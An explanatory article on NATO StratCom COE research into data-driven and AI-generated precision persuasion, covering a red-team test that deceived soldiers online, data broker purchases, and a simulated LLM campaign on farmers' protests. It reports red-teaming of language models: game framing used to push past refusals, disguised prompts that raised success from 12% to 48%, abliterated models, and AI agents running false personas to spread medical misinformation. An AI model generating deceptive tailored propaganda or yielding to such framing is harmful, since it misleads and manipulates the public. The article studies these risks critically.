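# NATO StratCom Centre of Excellence research on AI-enabled precision persuasion and microtargeting

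## The Centre, its reports and the idea of precision persuasion

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom COE, or the Centre) is a research and training body in Riga, Latvia. It studies how states and other groups try to influence people through the media, above all online. Since 2019 it has published a series of papers on how someone with personal data about an audience can identify the people most open to a message and tailor it to them. *AI in Precision Persuasion* (Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts, 2024) calls this precision persuasion. The work began with concerns about what soldiers reveal online. As language models (AI systems that write and analyse text on request) improved, it moved towards the messages a machine can write once the data has been collected.

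### A NATO-accredited body that does not speak for NATO

A NATO centre of excellence is a body that one or more nations set up and pay for because they have expertise in a particular field. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2026 Catalogue* (2026) lists thirty of them. Allied Command Transformation, based in Norfolk, Virginia, coordinates the centres but does not command them. NATO can request support from a centre, and the centre's steering committee then decides whether to commit any resources.

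In February 2013, Latvia offered to host a centre for strategic communications. According to NATO StratCom COE, the centre began work in January 2014, seven states (Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom) signed its founding agreement that July, and NATO accredited it on 1 September.

That agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* between Latvia's Ministry of Defence and six partner ministries, sets out who pays for the Centre. Each member nation's share of the running costs equals its share of the Centre's posts, whether or not it fills them, so a nation with three posts out of thirty would pay a tenth. Each nation also pays the salaries of its own staff, who remain employees of its armed forces or defence ministry and subject to its discipline. Latvia covered all the costs of the first year and appoints the director. The steering committee, on which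 each nation has one vote, approves the yearly programme of work and the budget by consensus, so any nation can block a proposal.

Sixteen NATO countries now sponsor the Centre, Australia takes part as a partner, and Belgium is joining. The United States, a member since 2020, may reduce its role. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in January that the Pentagon planned to scale back its part in NATO's advisory groups, which would affect about 200 military personnel and mostly involve the thirty centres of excellence. The cost formula would raise everyone else's share if the United States gave up its posts in Riga altogether, but not if it left them empty.

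A typical research report from the Centre carries a disclaimer that it "does not represent the opinions or policies of NATO or NATO StratCom COE". The findings are the named authors' own and commit neither NATO nor the Centre, even though the Centre publishes them.

The Centre nonetheless contributes to NATO doctrine and training. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Shaping the Future of Strategic Communications in NATO* (2025) credits it with the Alliance's first doctrine on the fundamentals of strategic communications and mentions plans for an AI laboratory there. In October 2026, teams from thirteen countries came to Latvia for the exercise SYNESIS 2026, where they tried to prevent panic in a society simulated by AI. According to Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026), the Centre's director, Jānis Sārts, said the teams could watch in real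 time whether they kept the public's confidence or lost it to the other side. The Centre's role in doctrine and training is a good reason to examine how strong the evidence in its research is.

NATO defines strategic communications as the coordinated use of the Alliance's communications to support its policies and operations (reproduced in Small Wars Journal). Those communications range from press work and public diplomacy to psychological operations. *Clarifying Digital Terms* (Bolt, Haiden and colleagues, 2020) defines the term more broadly, as everything an actor does to reach its objectives in a contested environment, and adds that it is by no means a synonym for online campaigns that use big data. Precision persuasion is therefore a small part of the Centre's field, though it has grown.

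### The vocabulary

The owner of a bicycle shop, for example, might buy a list of local households from a data broker, a company that collects, combines and sells personal data, usually without dealing with the people concerned. The list shows who has a new baby, who owns a car and who is over seventy. The owner guesses that a couple with a baby and no car would like a cargo bike. Inferring people's traits, opinions or likely behaviour from data in this way is called profiling. All the households like that couple's, targeted together, form an audience segment. The owner sends this segment an advert about the nursery run, and sends the over-seventies one about hills and electric motors. Sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on their personal data is called microtargeting.

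Now suppose the owner worries about the shop's own customer records and asks a friend to play the thief and see how much she can access. This is a red-team experiment, in which researchers act as the adversary to find weaknesses.

Precision persuasion applies the shop's method to a vote, a protest or a soldier's willingness to obey an order, instead of to the sale of a cargo bike. A workable definition would be persuasion in which the persuader uses data about an audience to select it and shape the message. This definition is inferred from usage, because the Centre has never used these words very strictly.

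The 2020 glossary does not define microtargeting, profiling or data broker, although Bolt and colleagues wrote it to give policymakers, soldiers, technology companies and academics a common vocabulary. Its twenty headwords run from "algorithm" to "virtual" and include "Big Tech Imperialism". The working group said that the list was not exhaustive, and it left out words that it thought belonged to computer science. But the three missing terms are hardly technical, and the Centre presented a study of data brokers four months later. The nearest entry is "digital engagement", which means interacting with intended audiences through information technology to "spark and shift conversations" for a strategic purpose, with no requirement that personal data be used.

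Haiduchyk and colleagues use "precision persuasion" throughout their introduction and research framework without defining it, and they use "targeted persuasion" and "precise persuasion" interchangeably with it. This affects how their results can be interpreted. For example, they count some German party adverts with AI-made pictures as precision persuasion, but the evidence they present is about the pictures, not the selection of an audience. A strict definition would require both a chosen audience and a message fitted to it.

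### Cambridge Analytica

The Centre's papers of 2019 and 2020 both start from the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz app that collected information on the people who took the quiz and on their friends. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Juršėnas, Karlauskas and colleagues (2021) give the usual figure of up to 87 million profiles and write that the firm used the information to influence voters in the 2016 US presidential election. They discuss the case under the heading of data brokers to show what large collections of personal data make possible, and they mention studies claiming that other organisations have since copied the method.

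"Used to influence" describes what the firm was trying to do and does not establish that it succeeded. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated the company and reported to Parliament in October 2020 that its methods were mostly familiar ones running on commonly available technology. It also found that the firm's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the data used to build its models, and that there was concern inside the company that its public claims were exaggerated. The regulator was investigating how data was handled and did not measure whether any votes changed. The case is therefore strong evidence that personal data on tens of millions of people can pass from a social network to a political consultancy without their knowledge, but weak evidence that adverts fitted to personality can swing an election.

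The literature that the scandal inspired tends to blur this distinction. Juršėnas and colleagues conclude that microtargeting is "generally an effective way to spread disinformation", because a message made for a particular person is likely to resonate with that person, and people who like a message are unlikely to report it to the website's administrators. That reluctance to report implies that a well-targeted falsehood may stay online longer than one sent to everybody, but the researchers do not measure whether it changes opinions. As a remedy, they want the companies that run advertising systems to be more open about the content of adverts, including targeted political ones.

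If a consultancy could profile American voters, a hostile state could presumably profile soldiers. The scandal therefore raised a narrower, more easily tested question for a military alliance.

### From exposed data to generated content

The publications that matter most for this subject are:

- January 2019: a red-team test on soldiers, based on what they and their contacts revealed on social media.
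- February 2020: *Camouflage for the Digital Domain*, on how armed forces can protect their people from the exposure of personal data.
- November 2020 (date of presentation): *Data Brokers and Security*, on the trade in personal data and the risks it creates.
- December 2021: *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, in which Juršėnas and colleagues survey the ways AI can help to make and spread disinformation.
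- 2022: *Trends in AI from Red and Blue Team Perspectives*, by Bergmanis-Korāts, Winshel and colleagues, on computer-generated data and on software that tries to read emotion in text.
- January 2024: *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities*, by Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues (2024), a guide, according to its abstract, for people who assess audiences and the information around them.
- August 2024: *AI in Precision Persuasion*, in which Haiduchyk and colleagues look for AI-made campaigns on social media and then simulate one themselves.

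The 2019 and 2020 papers are about data that people leak or companies sell. From 2021, the main subject is AI. Gundars Bergmanis-Korāts managed all four later projects and co-wrote three of the reports, so the four are better read as one group's developing view than as independent confirmations of it.

That view changed quite a lot in under three years. Juršėnas and colleagues were writing about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented in 2020. Its predecessor needed further training on specific texts to produce realistic propaganda, whereas GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the user's request. The researchers thought it could help malicious actors produce messages of moderate to high quality on an impressive scale. They also listed its faults: it contradicted itself over several paragraphs and lacked common sense, and models of its class were too big to run on a personal computer.

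Juršėnas and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence of whether propagandists were already using such tools, because the people who run networks of automated accounts (bots) do not publish their code. They drew on a 2019 study of online markets for fake engagement, in which 3,000 Instagram followers cost €18.24, or about 0.6 cents each, while random comments cost 62 cents each, roughly a hundred times as much. In an earlier survey of public bot software, researchers had inspected 85 active code collections by hand and found only two ready-made bots capable of passing for a human user. From this evidence, Juršėnas and colleagues inferred that content was still the expensive part, and that the need for human writers had held back the "troll farms" that post propaganda for pay. The inference is reasonable, but both sets of figures date from the year before GPT-3 appeared.

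Bergmanis-Korāts, Winshel and colleagues came to a similar judgement in *Trends in AI*. (They use red for the risks of AI and blue for its opportunities, so the "red team" of their title does not refer to an experiment.) They expected hostile and technically advanced countries to use AI to produce false stories and toxic comments about politics, but wrote that "we are not yet at that point", since producing such material at scale was usually impractical and costly. They borrowed an explanation from the disinformation researcher Tim Hwang, who had called online propagandists pragmatists. A crude edit, or a real photograph with a false caption, served their purpose for less money.

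By August 2024 the cost argument was much weaker. Haiduchyk and colleagues report that commercial models keep getting cheaper and that anyone can download many others for free. They also report that limited data about an audience was enough to generate powerful messages for a narrow group. Their summary is not entirely consistent, because they also say that most publicly available tools produce low-quality results. Still, the trend is clear and supports a 2021 forecast by Juršėnas and colleagues, who expected more efficient text generation within five years and thought it could rapidly increase the use of AI for articles, posts and comments. The limits they described in GPT-3 are no guide to the models of 2026. The Centre later published Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia's *Beyond Spam Bots*, subtitled "The Rise of AI-Powered Disinformation Machines".

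Data remains just as important when writing is cheaper, because a model can only tailor a message using information about its audience. The first of a tailored campaign's three steps is to obtain that data by buying it, tricking people into giving it away, or scraping, which means using software to copy public web pages in bulk. Websites defend themselves by altering their underlying code or testing whether a visitor is human, but Juršėnas and colleagues found that machine learning was already helping scrapers get past both defences. The second step, which language models have changed most, is to turn the data into profiles and segments and produce a message for each.

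The third step is to spread the message through paid adverts, fake accounts or ordinary posts that a platform's recommendation system promotes. The campaigner may not need their own AI for this step, because platforms already have systems that match content to the people most likely to respond. Juršėnas and colleagues point out that these systems cannot distinguish a malicious message from an ordinary product.

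## Getting personal data: a test on soldiers and a study of data brokers

In 2018, researchers from the Centre joined a military exercise in an allied country and tried to learn as much as they could about the soldiers taking part. They then used this information to try to make soldiers disobey orders. Two years later, the Centre tried to buy data about people in Latvia from commercial brokers. Deceiving the soldiers cost less and produced far more detailed information than going to the brokers.

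### The test on soldiers

The researchers worked inside the exercise's red team. Bay and Biteniece (2019) write in *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* that the team spent three to four weeks preparing by setting up accounts, studying what was already online and drafting messages. To protect the soldiers, the team stored none of the personal data it found.

The team began with "honeypot" pages on Facebook, designed to attract the people it wanted to study. Some republished news about the exercise and others imitated the armed forces' official page. The team bought Facebook adverts to find an audience, and soldiers liked the pages and joined closed groups that the team had also created. The researchers then looked up group members in search engines and public databases, followed their accounts, and used Facebook's friend suggestions to find other members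 of the armed forces. They also befriended soldiers under false identities and got them talking, a technique known as social engineering.

In this way the team identified every member of certain units, found the exact locations of several battalions, followed troop movements and learned the dates of the exercise's active phases. Soldiers revealed more in conversation than on their profiles. The team got a phone number, an email address and pictures of equipment from everyone it talked to, and could locate participants to within about a kilometre. Instagram was the best source of current information, while Twitter was useless because the soldiers hardly used it.

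Bay and Biteniece say only that the information enabled them to "instil undesirable behaviour". Bay, Batrla and Twetman (2020), in *Camouflage for the Digital Domain*, report that individual soldiers left their positions against orders. They also give the number of soldiers identified as more than 150 and the advertising budget as about $60. That sum excludes a month's work by a small team, but an adversary could easily afford both. The data included dating profiles and the names of partners and family members. ThePrint's *A NATO study successfully tricked soldiers into sharing sensitive data* reports that some of the people on dating apps were married, which could expose them to blackmail.

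Facebook was quickest to remove the most visible fakes. It suspended the pages that imitated the official one within one to two hours, but the other honeypot pages lasted two weeks, until someone reported them. Of four profiles impersonating real members of the armed forces, two lasted two hours, one lasted a day and one survived. A profile of an invented person also survived, as did the closed groups, which had given the researchers their list of people to pursue. The armed forces helped with the removals by reporting several of the fakes, and once circulated a warning about a page.

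The test is good evidence that soldiers were exposed, because the researchers obtained their information, but it is much weaker evidence about persuasion. Bay and Biteniece withhold their exact methods and success rates for operational security, so readers cannot tell whether half of the soldiers they tried to influence complied or one in fifty. There was also no comparison group of similar soldiers who received a crude fake order sent to everybody, so readers cannot tell whether a soldier who left his post after a message written for him would have done the same after a generic one. Bay and Biteniece conclude that personal data lets an adversary target messages precisely and influence soldiers successfully. They showed that they could do both, but not that the influence depended on the precision. They also report no use of machine learning, and people can carry out the techniques they list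 by hand.

Based on the test, Bay and colleagues advise commanders to assess what an adversary could find out, prevent leaks, and defend against the attacks that happen anyway. The assessment includes asking whether soldiers' families are likely to reveal information and who controls the traffic cameras in an area of operations. To prevent leaks, they want armed forces to teach safe online behaviour as routinely as fire safety, and to consider giving soldiers' households secure routers and privacy software. They accept that confiscating phones helps in particular situations, but think long operations and peacetime need other rules.

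Their own check of a fitness app in April 2019 suggests why rules alone are not enough. Users had logged more than 12,300 runs and 3,500 cycle rides on twenty routes inside one military base. Most had posted their full name and address, although the military had policies meant to limit such sharing.

### What data brokers sell

*Data Brokers and Security*, by Twetman and Bergmanis-Korāts, examines whether an adversary might be able to buy personal data instead of tricking people into revealing it. NATO StratCom COE presented the findings on 4 November 2020, when it still described the report as "upcoming", and Mannix (2022), in *Personal Data Exploitation and Social Media Manipulation as a Security Threat*, dates it to 2021. The report therefore came out in late 2020 or in 2021.

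Brokers draw on public records such as property and voter registers, commercial records such as loyalty cards, and online tracking. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korāts divide the resulting data into observed and inferred data. Observed data records something that happened, for example that a person visited web pages about bungee jumping. Inferred data is a guess from such records, for example that the person likes taking risks. More recently, The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) reported that people who requested their files from a major broker found information on their weight, their drinking and how likely they were to get a mammogram, which a broker can only infer.

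Brokers then turn the data into products. They may sell a plain list, or a segment that combines observed and inferred data, such as people interested in bungee jumping. A travel agency could use that segment to advertise holidays, and an insurer could use it to raise premiums. A look-alike model predicts what a person will do from the past behaviour of similar people, so a buyer can use a small group of known customers to find strangers who resemble them.

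All this depends on knowing which records belong to the same person. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korāts borrow an explanation from the Norwegian Consumer Council:

1. An app on a phone sends a broker the phone's advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the device, together with its IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection.
2. When the owner opens the app on the home Wi-Fi, the broker receives the home's IP address and adds it to the profile.
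3. A computer on the same Wi-Fi has the same IP address, so the broker infers that it belongs to the same person.
4. The broker can now follow that person's activity on both devices and show adverts on either.

None of these steps requires a name, and brokers sometimes defend their trade by calling the data anonymous. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK tested that claim in 2020. It paid a British broker 35,000 kroner (about $3,800) for location data on 140,000 phones, picked out those regularly at military bases, and tracked them after working hours to see where their owners lived.

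To use such data for persuasion, a campaigner has to connect it to a channel. Bay and Biteniece write that advertisers usually do this by uploading a list of people to a social media company, which matches the list to its users and lets the advertiser narrow it down with the company's own data. For example, a campaigner could target people who list "Country X Armed Forces" as their employer and seem to be thinking of changing mobile provider.

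Persuasion is only one of the dangers, however. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korāts sort the risks to armed forces by the type of asset at stake:

| Asset | Data that creates the risk | What an adversary could do |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Personal information, including preferences shown on social media; location | Blackmail people or publish their secrets; manipulate behaviour or opinion; impersonate people; spy on them |
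| Equipment | Device IDs; records of device use; credit card data | Gather intelligence on equipment; map communication patterns; steal card details |
| Information | Details of staff and of how they use computer systems | Trick selected people into giving up access; expose staff lists; leak or hack data |
| Facilities | Location, personal and user data | Find secret sites; identify who works there; enter by impersonating them |
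| Activities | Location; personal information | Track movements; find operations or exercises; disrupt them |

Manipulation is one of many entries in the table, although Twetman and Bergmanis-Korāts add that an adversary could disrupt an exercise by trying to influence the people in it. Mannix, who cites their work, argues that the exploitation of personal data threatens NATO because it is "inextricably tied to social media manipulation". The table does not support so strong a claim, since a missile crew can use location data to find a barracks without trying to influence anyone.

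### Shopping for data in Latvia

Most of the well-known demonstrations of what data brokers sell come from the United States. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korāts wanted to know whether the same was possible in Latvia, a country of fewer than two million people. On Datarade, a search service for data sellers, they found 82 categories of data on Latvia from some 300 companies, but many of the categories contained a single data set or very few records.

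The researchers then contacted three brokers. The cheapest quoted a base price of just under £3,000, and an American company wanted more than six times as much. None could give an accurate final price because there was so little data. The researchers struggled to find data sets detailed enough to track or identify anyone, and the few suitable ones were too expensive for the experiment. The brokers also preferred to sell processed data, and they asked how the buyers would use and store it. The researchers ended up buying no raw data.

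Instead they paid a four-figure sum to a marketing research company in Eastern Europe for an analysis of a target audience in Riga. The company used advertising IDs to select phones whose GPS position fell within the target area at least three times on different days in the summer of 2020. This produced an audience of just over 100,000 people. The analysis covered their age, gender and civil status, the shops and bars they preferred, the apps and websites they used most, and the areas where they spent their days and nights. It also recommended channels for reaching them.

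Twetman and Bergmanis-Korāts listed what an adversary could do with this data. They thought that combining demographic details with locations could identify individuals and perhaps reveal who worked at a military site. They also pointed out that an audience's preferred news websites show where to place a deception. The second idea is more convincing, because a description of an audience is enough to choose a channel but may not be enough to find one person in it. They report no attempt at either, so their statement that the analysis "confirmed" some of the risks is too strong.

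The quality of the data is another obstacle. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korāts estimate that on average only 50–60% of brokers' data is precise, but they don't explain how they reached the figure or what they counted as precise. It fits the experience of a journalist they cite, who paid $50 for a report on herself and found about half of it wrong. An advertiser or propagandist who reaches the wrong person half the time loses a little money, but the same error rate would be a serious problem for someone trying to blackmail a particular officer.

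They conclude overall that brokers are a weak link in national security, but that the risk is much smaller where data is scarce and expensive. This seems right, and an American experiment shows the contrast. In a study published in 2023, researchers at Duke University bought data on US military personnel, including health and financial details, for as little as 12 cents a record, making some of the purchases through an Asian web domain. Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, gives the total as nearly 30,000 service members and 5,000 friends and relatives. In Latvia, three brokers' caution and high prices may have protected people, but a richer or more patient buyer could have kept looking.

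### What the Centre recommended

Twetman and Bergmanis-Korāts name four weaknesses in the data broker industry. Brokers hold too much data and draw inferences from it without restraint. They store it insecurely and often indefinitely, do not control what their customers do with it, and reveal little about how they obtain it.

They advise regulators to tackle all four, for example by limiting brokers' ability to collect and keep data they do not immediately need. They also want people to understand what they agree to when they accept cookies or switch on GPS. Licata, a former US Justice Department official, gives a good reason to put more weight on the first proposal. He argues that privacy law relies on individual choices, whereas the danger to national security comes from bulk data, and that a hostile state able to buy 30,000 records does not need to get past any one person's privacy settings.

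The two researchers give NATO five recommendations. Armed forces should treat awareness as a first step that counts only if behaviour changes. They should protect data as they would critical infrastructure, and use training and rules on private phones to control the data their people and devices generate. They should also keep using red teams to look for weaknesses, and exploit the potential of data themselves.

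That last recommendation conflicts somewhat with the others, because a government that buys from brokers helps sustain the market that exposes its own soldiers. European intelligence services already buy from them. In interface's *Data bought, rights ignored*, all but one of the delegations from oversight bodies said nobody tells them when the services sign new contracts for commercial data, and none could block such a contract.

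### The law since 2020

The European Union's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using such data. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korāts said it had made the data broker industry somewhat more transparent. After NRK's purchase, the British and Norwegian data protection authorities began to examine the broker.

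CSIS's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation* is more pessimistic and calls the GDPR insufficient against this threat. Its main example is a Lithuanian company that supplied an American broker with location data covering US forces in Europe. Journalists obtained hundreds of thousands of location signals from bases in Germany, including one that reportedly stores nuclear weapons, and could follow devices to the schools of soldiers' children. The case shows that a company inside the EU could supply the kind of data the Centre had warned about, though not how many other sales the GDPR has prevented. Governments still regard the problem as unsolved. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has warned defence companies that Russia may exploit such data, and RUSI's *Data brokers pose security risks to army personnel, Estonia says* (2026) reports a similar concern in Estonia.

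The United States has gone further in treating the trade as a security problem. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 forbids brokers to give China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or any entity they control, access to sensitive data that identifies Americans. It covers only companies that sell data they did not collect directly from the people it describes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the law, lists precise location and membership of the armed forces among the protected data and gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. In February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 brokers that offered information on military status, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026). The letters did not accuse the brokers of breaking the law.

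A Justice Department rule covers more than brokers. It bans or restricts sales, supplier contracts, jobs and investments that would give hostile countries access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk, or to data related to the government. It took effect in stages from April 2025 and applied in full from 6 October 2025, according to the law firm White & Case (2026). Licata is not a neutral source, since he helped run the programme and wants Congress to fund it. He describes it as largely inert since April 2025, notes that the administration requested no money for it for 2027, and was still calling for its first civil enforcement actions in August 2026. Both measures are designed to protect Americans' data, so they do little for a Latvian or Estonian soldier.

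Licata reports that 33 brokers told the state of California that in 2025 they had sold data to, or shared it with, governments or companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The 2024 statute was already in force, but the disclosures do not show that the data concerned soldiers or that any particular sale was illegal.

The most serious evidence comes from the war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026. In April, US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, told Congress that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. According to a press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers*, the Pentagon had still not disabled the advertising ID on the phones it issues, although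 two federal security agencies had recommended this for years. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *US military troops can still be hit by targeted attacks* that the Pentagon had done so by September, but troops remained exposed. One likely reason is that Central Command allows them to carry personal phones.

Central Command's reports concern tracking and targeting. The closest case to the Centre's test on soldiers was a separate one, in which US troops in the region received threatening messages, some directly on WhatsApp, saying that they were under surveillance and that drones and missiles could hit them. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the messages appeared to come from Handala Hack, a group linked to Iran, but not how the senders got the soldiers' numbers. The numbers could have come from a broker, a hack or, as in 2018, the soldiers themselves.

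## From public posts to tailored messages: the 2024 simulated campaign

In the second half of *AI in Precision Persuasion*, Haiduchyk and colleagues ran a red-team experiment to find out how much a campaign could do with public posts, which even a propagandist who cannot afford a broker's data can read. They took the farmers' protests that blocked roads across Europe in early 2024, looked for people who disliked the protests, and used language models to work out how to change those people's minds. They wrote the messages but did not publish them.

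### Finding people to persuade

The researchers had already collected German- and Russian-language posts about the protests from Facebook, X and the Russian network VKontakte. They wanted real people whom no existing campaign had influenced, so they removed accounts that looked automated or coordinated, such as those that posted duplicate text within ten minutes.

The researchers then had to work out which of the remaining users did not support the farmers. Ordinary sentiment analysis can't reliably show this because it labels a whole post positive or negative. Someone who curses the government for ruining farmers has written a negative post but is on the farmers' side. The researchers instead used targeted sentiment analysis. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo each post and a target, such as the farmers' protest, and the model labelled the attitude the post expressed towards that target.

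This left 594 accounts on Facebook, 570 on X and 510 on VKontakte, with nearly 680,000 posts between them. Haiduchyk and colleagues say the model gave good results but report no error rate, so some supporters of the protests may have been classed as opponents.

To see what these people talked about, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map. Texts with similar meanings get nearby coordinates, so a post about tractors on a motorway lands near one about farmers closing a road, even if the two share few words. Each post had roughly 1,500 coordinates, which a second program reduced to 200, keeping neighbouring posts together as far as possible. A clustering algorithm then grouped the posts in crowded regions of the map and set aside isolated posts as noise. The researchers did not know how many groups there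 would be, and this algorithm did not require them to set a number in advance.

The researchers manually merged the 90 clusters found on Facebook, 115 on X and 163 on VKontakte into broader topics. Farming was a small part of what these users discussed. The protests were among the five largest topics only on X, and on VKontakte four of the five concerned wars and armed forces. The researchers kept the posts on the most relevant topics for the next step.

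### Describing the Facebook segment

An assistant built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, read the posts and sorted their writers into segments. The researchers' instructions named the segments they were interested in, including opponents of the farmers' protests. The model therefore described a group that the researchers had already selected for its opinions, rather than discovering it.

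On Facebook, it described people who opposed the protests largely because they supported environmental rules and thought right-wing extremists had hijacked the movement. On X, opponents complained more about economic damage and disruption. On VKontakte, they stressed support for government policy and for law and order.

The researchers then asked the assistant to apply COM-B, a model of behaviour change that psychologists published in 2011. In COM-B, a behaviour (B) depends on capability (C), opportunity (O) and motivation (M). Someone who does not cycle to work may be unable to ride, have no safe route, or simply not want to, and each obstacle needs a different remedy. Here the "behaviour" was an attitude, since the aim was to turn condemnation of the farmers into support. For the Facebook segment, the assistant produced this analysis:

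| Factor | What the model inferred | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | They know a lot about environmental policy and about extremists in the protests | Inform them about the economic pressure on small and medium-sized farms |
| Opportunity | They hear that the far right has taken over the protests, and have little direct contact with farmers | Publicise farmers who use sustainable methods; organise farm visits and forums |
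| Motivation | They want to protect the environment and democracy, and react badly to disruption | Stress goals that farmers and environmentalists share; tell success stories |

These suggestions are sensible, although a campaigner could have guessed most of them from the short description of the segment. The model also went beyond its evidence when it inferred that these users had little direct contact with farmers because they interacted mainly through social media and the news. It had access only to their social media posts.

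Finally, Haiduchyk and colleagues had the assistant rate each segment's agreeableness from -1 to 1. Agreeableness is roughly a person's willingness to consider the needs of others, and is one of five traits psychologists often use to describe personality. The researchers thought the score could help a campaigner decide how assertive a message should be.

All three segments scored -0.5 on agreeableness, so the score was no reason to write differently for any of them. It may not have measured personality at all, because the assistant based it partly on the amount of negative sentiment in the posts, and the researchers had chosen these people because they were negative about the protests.

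Seven months earlier, in the Centre's *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities*, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had warned about this kind of profiling. They wrote that observers tend to overrate character and underrate circumstances when explaining people's behaviour, and that campaigns built on personality traits repeat the mistake. They preferred COM-B because its "opportunity" component covers a person's surroundings.

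### How five models responded

The researchers then put the audience description into a prompt, the written request a user gives a model. Each prompt also set out the model's role and goal, background on the protests, and the kind of message they wanted. They asked for a "sensible" version, meant to question the audience's view without attacking it, and a "confrontational" one, meant to provoke anger at the government.

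The researchers tested three commercial models and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (the Centre calls them open-source). Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet refused to write even the sensible version. It offered a neutral summary of the farmers' grievances instead, and still refused when the researchers presented the task as a game. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both versions but refused to write offensive and violent posts. The open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and xAI's Grok-1, never refused and produced obscene abuse of named politicians.

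The sensible messages did fit their audiences. Gemini's Facebook post praised the reader's commitment to sustainability, then argued that farmers wanted fair prices and that most of them were not radicals. The researchers had told Gemini that the audience worried about extremists but not how many extremists there were, so Gemini supplied the reassuring claim itself. Haiduchyk and colleagues rightly treat this as a danger, because a model can answer an audience's objection without evidence that the answer is true.

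The campaign was supposed to make readers sympathise with the farmers, but GPT-4o's confrontational post for X appealed to the resentment they already felt about the disruption. It attacked the government, as requested, but for letting farmers plunge people's lives into chaos. The researchers present the post as a success because it was as hostile as they had asked. They also cite research that hostile messages get more engagement, but a reader who shares this post has not moved towards sympathy with the farmers and may have moved away from it.

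The Centre recommended maintaining and raising the standards for safeguards on both kinds of model. It also wanted regulators to examine open-weight models more closely, which the European Union's AI Act partly exempts. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds was thin, since the researchers tested five models and do not say how many requests they made to each.

### Safeguards since 2024

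Those five models are now history, and the Centre has run a larger test. For *Beyond Spam Bots*, published in April 2026, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia red-teamed eight newer models with automated requests for misinformation, other harmful content and toxic language. The scores give the percentage of requests that produced something against the rules:

| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content | Toxic language |
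|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.75 | 0 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 0.25 | 14.77 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25 | 3.75 | 7.73 |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25 | 11.78 | 10.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75 | 0.5 | 13.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25 | 3.5 | 20.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25 | 30.5 | 4.56 |
| Huihui AI (abliterated) | 80 | 74.5 | 10 |

An "abliterated" model is an open-weight model altered to remove its tendency to refuse. The abliterated model had by far the highest score for harmful content, which supports the Centre's concern about models that anyone can modify. Commercial and open-weight models differed less clearly on misinformation, where Gemini, a commercial model, scored only three points below the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. The toxicity scores are harder to believe, because the model with no safeguards was rated less toxic than GPT-5.

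The wording of a request also affected its success rate. Plain requests succeeded 12% of the time, while a single elaborate prompt that disguised the purpose succeeded 48%.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also describe a seven-day campaign against heart medication, in which a team of AI agents created five false personas and targeted a Reddit forum for people with health anxiety. They report that it reached more than 85,000 users, that 347 real people repeated its claims, and that searches for "natural heart supplements" rose by 35%. They do not explain how they obtained these figures or say whether the campaign was real or simulated. A real campaign would have spread false medical advice to anxious people, and a simulated one could not have led 347 real people to repeat its claims. The figures should not count as evidence of persuasion until the Centre explains them.

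Other research suggests that developers can make safeguards work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models discuss a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. Several leading models could strengthen people's belief about as readily as they could weaken it, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the conspiracy. Telling the models to use only accurate information also made their arguments for the conspiracy much less effective. But such safeguards would not stop most of the messages in the Centre's simulation, because a post that flatters environmentalists and asks for fair farm prices doesn't have to contain anything false.

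### Does tailoring persuade?

Haiduchyk and colleagues showed that a small team with commercial tools can use public posts to produce plausible tailored messages. They call such messages "powerful", but nobody outside the team read them, so the team could not measure persuasion. The exercise with soldiers remains the Centre's only test of influence on people. The simulated campaign was also less precise than its name suggests, because it targeted one segment per platform and had no messages for individuals. A useful check would have been to give the models the same task without the audience description and show both versions to readers.

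Other researchers have compared tailored messages with untailored ones. In 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts gave people's demographic and political details to GPT-4, which wrote each person a message on a political issue. Across 8,587 participants, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that microtargeted messages did little better than a single generic one.

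Salvi and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence that personal data aids persuasion. They had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents details such as the participant's age, education and politics. In debates where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 with these details beat humans 64.4% of the time. Without them, its advantage over humans was too small to distinguish from chance. But the 64.4% figure compares GPT-4 with humans rather than tailored arguments with untailored ones, so it cannot all be attributed to the data.

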